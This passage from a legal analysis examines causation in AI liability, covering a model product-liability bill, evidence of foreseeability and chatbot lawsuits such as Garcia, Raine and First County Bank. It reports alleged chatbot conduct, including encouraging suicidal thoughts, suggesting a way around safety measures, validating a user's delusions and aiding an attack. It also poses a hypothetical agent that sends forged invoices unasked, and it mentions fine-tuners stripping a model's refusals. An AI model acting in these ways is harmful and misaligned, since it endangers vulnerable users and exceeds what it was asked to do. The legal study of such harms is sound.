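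If no known method stops a determined fine-tuner from removing a model's refusals, the clinic can only argue that the developer should not have published the weights. Ramakrishnan notes that open release can also help independent safety researchers and reduce the market power of a few companies. Anyone can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, so a rule that made developers pay whenever this happened would put those benefits at risk.

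### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, in July 2026. The bill would classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It covers models that have abilities in at least two domains, such as language and planning, and that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control.

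The bill ends the developer's responsibility if a third party has "substantially altered" the model. The alteration must have caused the harm proximately, and it must have changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any change the developer knew or should have known the release would make possible. A company that publishes weights without robust refusals would therefore seldom qualify for this exemption, because it is common knowledge that refusals are easy to remove.

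The developer has to prove both parts of the exception. Suppose the evidence makes it 65 per cent likely that nobody could have foreseen the fine-tuner's change, and 70 per cent likely that, if so, the change was the proximate cause. The probability that both are true is 0.65 × 0.7, or about 46 per cent, so the developer remains a manufacturer. The revised EU directive places a similar burden on the original developer.

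Under the bill, if the model is defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. A "deployer" is anybody who uses a model, including the person who defrauded the clinic. The clinic could therefore collect the fraudster's share of its loss from the base developer if the developer's own conduct was a proximate cause. The developer could then seek contribution from the others, and a court would divide the loss according to each party's causal role, its part in creating the defect, its information about the risks and its closeness to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that require others to cover the developer's liability.

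The bill would not settle whether a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility. It makes liability depend on proximate cause without defining it, so a developer could still argue under existing state law that the crime was a superseding cause. The bill is also inconsistent about whether a harm can have more than one proximate cause. Its exception for altered models applies when the alteration is "the" proximate cause, while shared liability requires only "a" proximate cause. If a weak safeguard and a fine-tuner's change both contributed to a harm, each side could find support in the text.

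The bill may also treat routine fine-tuning too harshly. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer would probably still count as a manufacturer of the university's faulty diagnostic tool, and would have to rely on showing that its own conduct was not a proximate cause. The bill would probably not help the clinic, because state product liability law usually excludes purely financial losses.

### Evidence of what the developer could foresee

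Under either test of proximate cause, a claimant needs evidence of the dangers the developer knew about or should have discovered. The table lists the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can help to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | The model could do this kind of harm | The tests were about another danger or an earlier version |
| Reports by red teams, people whom the developer asks to attack its model | How easily a user could get past the safeguards | The developer fixed the weakness before release |
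| Reports of earlier misuse | Criminals were already using such models in this way | They used a different model, or the reports came too late |
| Warnings from staff or outside researchers | The developer knew of this weakness | The warning was vague, or one of hundreds |
| Published research on removing safeguards | The fine-tuner's change was no surprise | Every comparable model has the same weakness |
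| Licence terms that forbid removing safeguards | The developer expected people to try | The terms were a reasonable precaution |

When a developer learned of a risk matters as much as what it learned. For an open-weight model, the court would look mainly at what the developer could have known when it published the weights, because the developer cannot recall them. The developer of a closed model can act until the harm occurs, so a misuse report that arrives a month after release may be the best evidence against it. A claimant would emphasise, for example, OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the alert of 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

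The claimant must also decide how broadly to describe the danger. Courts usually choose a description between this fraudster targeting this clinic, which no developer could have foreseen, and misuse in general, which every developer can foresee. They might ask, for example, whether the developer could foresee that people would use an altered copy to forge business documents. A red-team report showing that a slightly altered model writes convincing invoices would help the clinic far more than a general statement that AI can assist crime.

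Ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will behave because it fails in ways that humans don't. Foreseeing its behavior therefore depends largely on tests by developers, who have little incentive to run them. Rane calls this the foreseeability paradox. The legal standard partly corrects it by holding a defendant responsible for what a reasonable developer would have discovered. A claimant can use tests by other companies and by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute to prove what the defendant should have discovered. Test results can also help the developer if they show that it found a danger and took sensible precautions.

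The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep records of tests, incidents and model behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an inference against it when deciding whether the model was defective. That would make it easier to prove what the developer knew, but a court would still have to decide whether the harm was one of the risks the developer should have guarded against.

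### When the developer blames the AI

A developer might also argue that the AI system itself broke the chain of causation. Suppose an agent is told to raise money for a start-up and sends forged invoices to a clinic, though no one asked it to. Because no person chose to commit the fraud, the developer might describe the agent's decision as the superseding act.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore applies to fine-tuners and deployers as well as the original developer.

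AB 316 mainly stops a jury from treating an AI agent as an independent wrongdoer. A defendant can still argue that the harm would have happened without the AI, that it was not foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. The statute would therefore not help the clinic in its actual dispute, where the developer blames two people. Even in the agent's case, the developer could use much the same facts to argue instead that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would commit fraud.

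The Taskforce reaches a similar position in England without a statute. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The Future of Life Institute's bill would go further than either by ruling out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design, and by treating a harmful output as the model's product whether or not anybody foresaw it. The claimant would still have to prove a defect, and the developer could still argue that the user asked for exactly what the model produced.

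## How causation has been argued in the lawsuits so far

No court appears yet to have decided, on evidence, whether a chatbot caused a death or an injury. The best-known suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended in a settlement, and the other chatbot suits described below have not reached trial. Judges have mostly considered only whether the claimants' allegations, if true, would be enough to support their claims. In the closest case to reach a verdict, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 over harm to a young user, but that case was not about a chatbot.

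### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders used to work. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gives Garcia's account. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. He was exchanging messages with it moments before he died.

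By Garcia's own account, a therapist had diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was to blame. The defendants could have used that diagnosis at trial to argue that something else caused his death. Garcia could have replied that the therapist did not know about the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let every claim go forward except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the decision shows what Garcia would have had to prove but not whether Garcia could prove it.

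Conway treated the app as a product, but only for harm that arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to design choices, such as the lack of an age check and the human mannerisms that made characters seem real. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

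That is a but-for argument, and it would have been hard to prove. A boy turned away by an age check might have entered a false age. An expert could rerun the saved conversations without the human mannerisms and measure how the replies changed, but nobody could find out how Sewell would have responded to the new replies over ten months. A replay experiment works better for the clinic's invoices, because the software produces them with little input from the user.

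The claims against Google most resemble the clinic's problem of several firms in one chain. Under Florida law, a company that makes a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if its substantial participation in building the component into a product makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Garcia alleged that Google engineers had first built the underlying model. Conway said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But she found it sufficient that Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service.

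The point about chips is weaker than it seems, because the app needed electricity just as much. Garcia's stronger allegation was that Google employees had researched the dangers of such chatbots before the app existed. The allegation supported her separate claim that Google aided and abetted the wrong, which required actual knowledge and help that was a substantial factor in causing it. Conway distinguished *Taamneh*, in which Twitter had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

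Causation also arose in the claim that the defendants had failed to warn parents. In Florida, someone who did not read a product's warnings, or who already knew of the danger, cannot establish that a missing warning was the proximate cause of the harm. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a claimant to allege a history of heeding warnings, and found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known.

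In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the ruling would encourage more suits, but suggested that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope. *Garcia* did not test his view, because the parties agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing on 7 January 2026 recorded an agreement with all the defendants. The settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms, according to Dawn. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

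### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They had found his long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they could easily show which product he had used. They allege that the chatbot, then running the model GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

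In October 2025 the Raines added an allegation to support tortious-aspect causation. They claim that OpenAI twice loosened its instructions to the model about conversations about self-harm, the second time in February 2025. They say Adam went from dozens of messages a day in January, 1.6 per cent of them with self-harm content, to about 300 a day in April, 17 per cent of them with such content. By those figures, his messages with self-harm content rose from roughly one a day to about fifty.

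If the figures are right, the timing fits the Raines' theory, but it also fits the theory that Adam's illness was getting worse. A person whose distress was growing would probably write more often, and more often about self-harm, whatever instructions the model had. A better comparison would cover thousands of similar users before and after the change, and only OpenAI has the data for it. An expert could also rerun Adam's conversations under the older instructions and count how often the model broke off or urged him to get help. That would establish how OpenAI's change affected the model's behavior, but its effect on Adam would still have to be inferred.

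OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his misuse of the product, saying he was under 18, had no parental consent and had bypassed its safety measures. His parents allege that the chatbot suggested a way to bypass them.

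These arguments concern different parts of the claim. The earlier illness bears on factual causation, because it suggests that the death might have happened anyway. The referrals to help resemble evidence that a customer ignored a warning. Misuse bears mainly on proximate cause and the division of fault, and that argument is weak if the company could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without permission.

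The earlier illness is the most serious of the three, but it does not defeat the claim by itself, because a defendant normally cannot escape liability merely because a healthier person would not have been harmed. The Raines need to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, which would be harder if the judge included the optional but-for sentence in California's jury instruction.

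General evidence also cannot settle whether a chatbot caused a teenager's self-harm in the way an uplift study might settle causation in a case about hacking. Researchers cannot ethically assign unwell teenagers at random to a chatbot that might encourage them to harm themselves. Studies of people who chose to use chatbots cannot easily separate cause from effect, since lonely or depressed people may be more likely to confide in one.

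In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Both *Raine* and *First County Bank v. OpenAI* appear in the court's *Order Re* (2026). The judge did not approve the claimants' team of lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on causation since.

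### First County Bank v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that he had a divine purpose, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

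About three weeks later, Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to put that case on hold because it was similar to the state suit. In April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, Courthouse News reports, because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case whether it contributed to the suicide. Seeborg did not decide either question.

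The two estates rely on largely the same conversations, but the mother's estate is in a better position on fault. She was not the user, accepted no terms of service and did nothing that OpenAI could call misuse. However, her estate must overcome the argument that her son's crime was a superseding cause.

Evidence that Soelberg was severely deluded could both help and hurt his mother's estate. It would make the killing look less like the free choice that courts have treated as breaking the chain of causation, but it would also make it more plausible that he would have turned violent without a chatbot. The estate's best evidence would therefore concern how the delusion developed. Medical records, messages and social media posts from before he used ChatGPT might show that he did not yet suspect his mother. If he already did, the estate would have to argue that the chatbot turned a suspicion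 into a firm belief, which is harder to prove from records.

The bank's lawyers quoted from videos that Soelberg had posted online of his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI refused to give them the full chat history. Soelberg chose what to post, so the missing conversations could contain encouragement of violence or repeated advice to see a doctor.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. People who never used a chatbot can therefore sometimes obtain records of what it told someone else.

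### The Florida State University shooting

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled.

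In August, a survivor separately sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI's motion is mostly about duty and foreseeability, but each theory of what the company did wrong also raises its own problem of factual causation. One theory is that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and told the police. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a careful company would have noticed the messages, a 70 per cent chance that it would then have called the police, and a 60 per cent chance that the police would then have stopped the attack. The chance that reasonable care would have prevented the attack is then only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. The timing of the messages could change this estimate a great deal, because the police would be far more likely to stop the attack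 with a month's warning than with a warning that morning.

Another theory is that ChatGPT should have refused to answer the gunman. Causation then depends on what he would have done with an ordinary search engine instead. OpenAI has said publicly that the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. If so, a refusal might have changed little. His search history could test this defence by showing whether he had already looked up the same facts elsewhere.

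A claim that the chatbot encouraged him would avoid the problem that he could have found the same information with a search engine, since search results do not encourage anyone. The widow would then need messages in which the chatbot encouraged him, and evidence that he was still undecided when he read them.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the March 2026 case was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and that the two services had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The case was the first in America over social media addiction to reach a jury, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) from the Social Media Victims Law Center, whose lawyers represented her.

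Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube contains seven questions, two of them about causation. Jurors had to decide whether YouTube's negligence and its failure to warn were each "a substantial factor in causing harm" to K.G.M., and they answered yes to both. Both questions concern the company's fault, as tortious-aspect causation requires.

Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the companies argued nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s troubled home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. That defence suited a but-for test better than the question on the verdict form, because a juror could accept that her home life caused most of the harm and still find that the apps contributed substantially.

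Her lawyers relied on features meant to hold a child's attention, such as endless feeds, and on internal documents about attracting young users. The documents are mainly evidence of carelessness, but Ramakrishnan notes that such evidence can also help a claimant prove causation.

The jury deliberated for nine days and divided ten to two, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, whom MLex cites. California requires nine of twelve jurors for a civil verdict, so she would have had no verdict if two more had disagreed. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, a judgment rather than a measurement. Meta's share was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that the jury then added the same sums in punitive damages.

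On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. She found substantial evidence that the design features had harmed K.G.M., and noted that the jury had been told repeatedly not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Her finding means only that the evidence was enough to support the verdict, not that she would have reached it herself. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July and will make their full arguments later. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled.

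The verdict is the best available guide to the California chatbot suits because in both, the substantial-factor test applies, the claimants blame design choices, and the defendants point to earlier troubles. It shows that a jury can find causation, and a trial judge can let that finding stand, even when a young person's illness had several possible causes.

K.G.M.'s case is a weaker guide to suits over a death. Depression that develops over years can be partly due to an app, and a jury can award damages for the app's part in making it worse. A suicide or a killing is a single event, so the defence that it would have happened anyway is much stronger. K.G.M. could also describe her own experience to the jury, whereas in *Raine* and *First County Bank* the only first-hand account is in the messages. She also did not ask the jury to hold a company liable for somebody else's crime.

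Separating design from content also works less well for a chatbot. Instagram could switch off its endless feed and still show the same posts, so a jury can consider the effect of the feed alone. But a chatbot's design determines what it writes. If its makers train it to agree with users, the agreement appears in its replies, and a court that excluded those would exclude most of the evidence of harm. Chatbot claimants therefore have reason to ask for the opposite instruction, which would let the jury consider the conversations as a result of the design.

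### Arguments over what would have happened anyway

In all the chatbot suits, the claimants knew from the start which service the user had used, because a family had the user's device, the user had posted the conversations, or the police had obtained them. The parties dispute whether the conversations made a difference. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a student-journal article on such suits, predicted that the negligence and wrongful death claims would probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts.

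Two suits over medical advice raise more familiar questions, because courts have long dealt with both kinds of claim in cases against doctors. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The table shows what OpenAI could argue would have happened without its alleged fault, and which records could test that argument.

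| Suit | What OpenAI could argue | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | His earlier illness would have led to the same death | Medical records; his conversations rerun under older instructions |
| *First County Bank* | The son's delusions would have turned violent anyway | His messages from before he used ChatGPT; the full chat history |
| Florida State University | He would have found the same facts by searching, or no warning would have come in time | His search history; the times of his messages and of any alerts |
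| Epilepsy death | She had already decided to reduce the medicine | Her first question to the chatbot; messages to her doctor; pharmacy records |
| Pulmonary embolism | He would have waited anyway, or earlier care would not have prevented it | The dates of his symptoms; medical opinion on when treatment would have worked |

Not every suit requires proof that a model caused an injury. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A state suing under its consumer protection law can often win penalties for a deceptive or unfair practice without proving that the practice injured a particular person. Documents from those cases might later help families who must prove causation.

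None of these suits concerns an open-weight model or a copy that somebody else fine-tuned. In most of them OpenAI developed the model, hosted it and ran the application, so the claimants did not have to divide the harm among separate firms in a supply chain. *Garcia* raised that problem through the claims against Google, but the settlement left it undecided. Lawyers' choice of cases probably explains part of this pattern, since a family with a complete chat history is a far better client than one with only a suspicion. The pattern is therefore not evidence that open-weight models do less harm. These cases would give the clinic's lawyers little help with their first task, proving whose model wrote the invoices.
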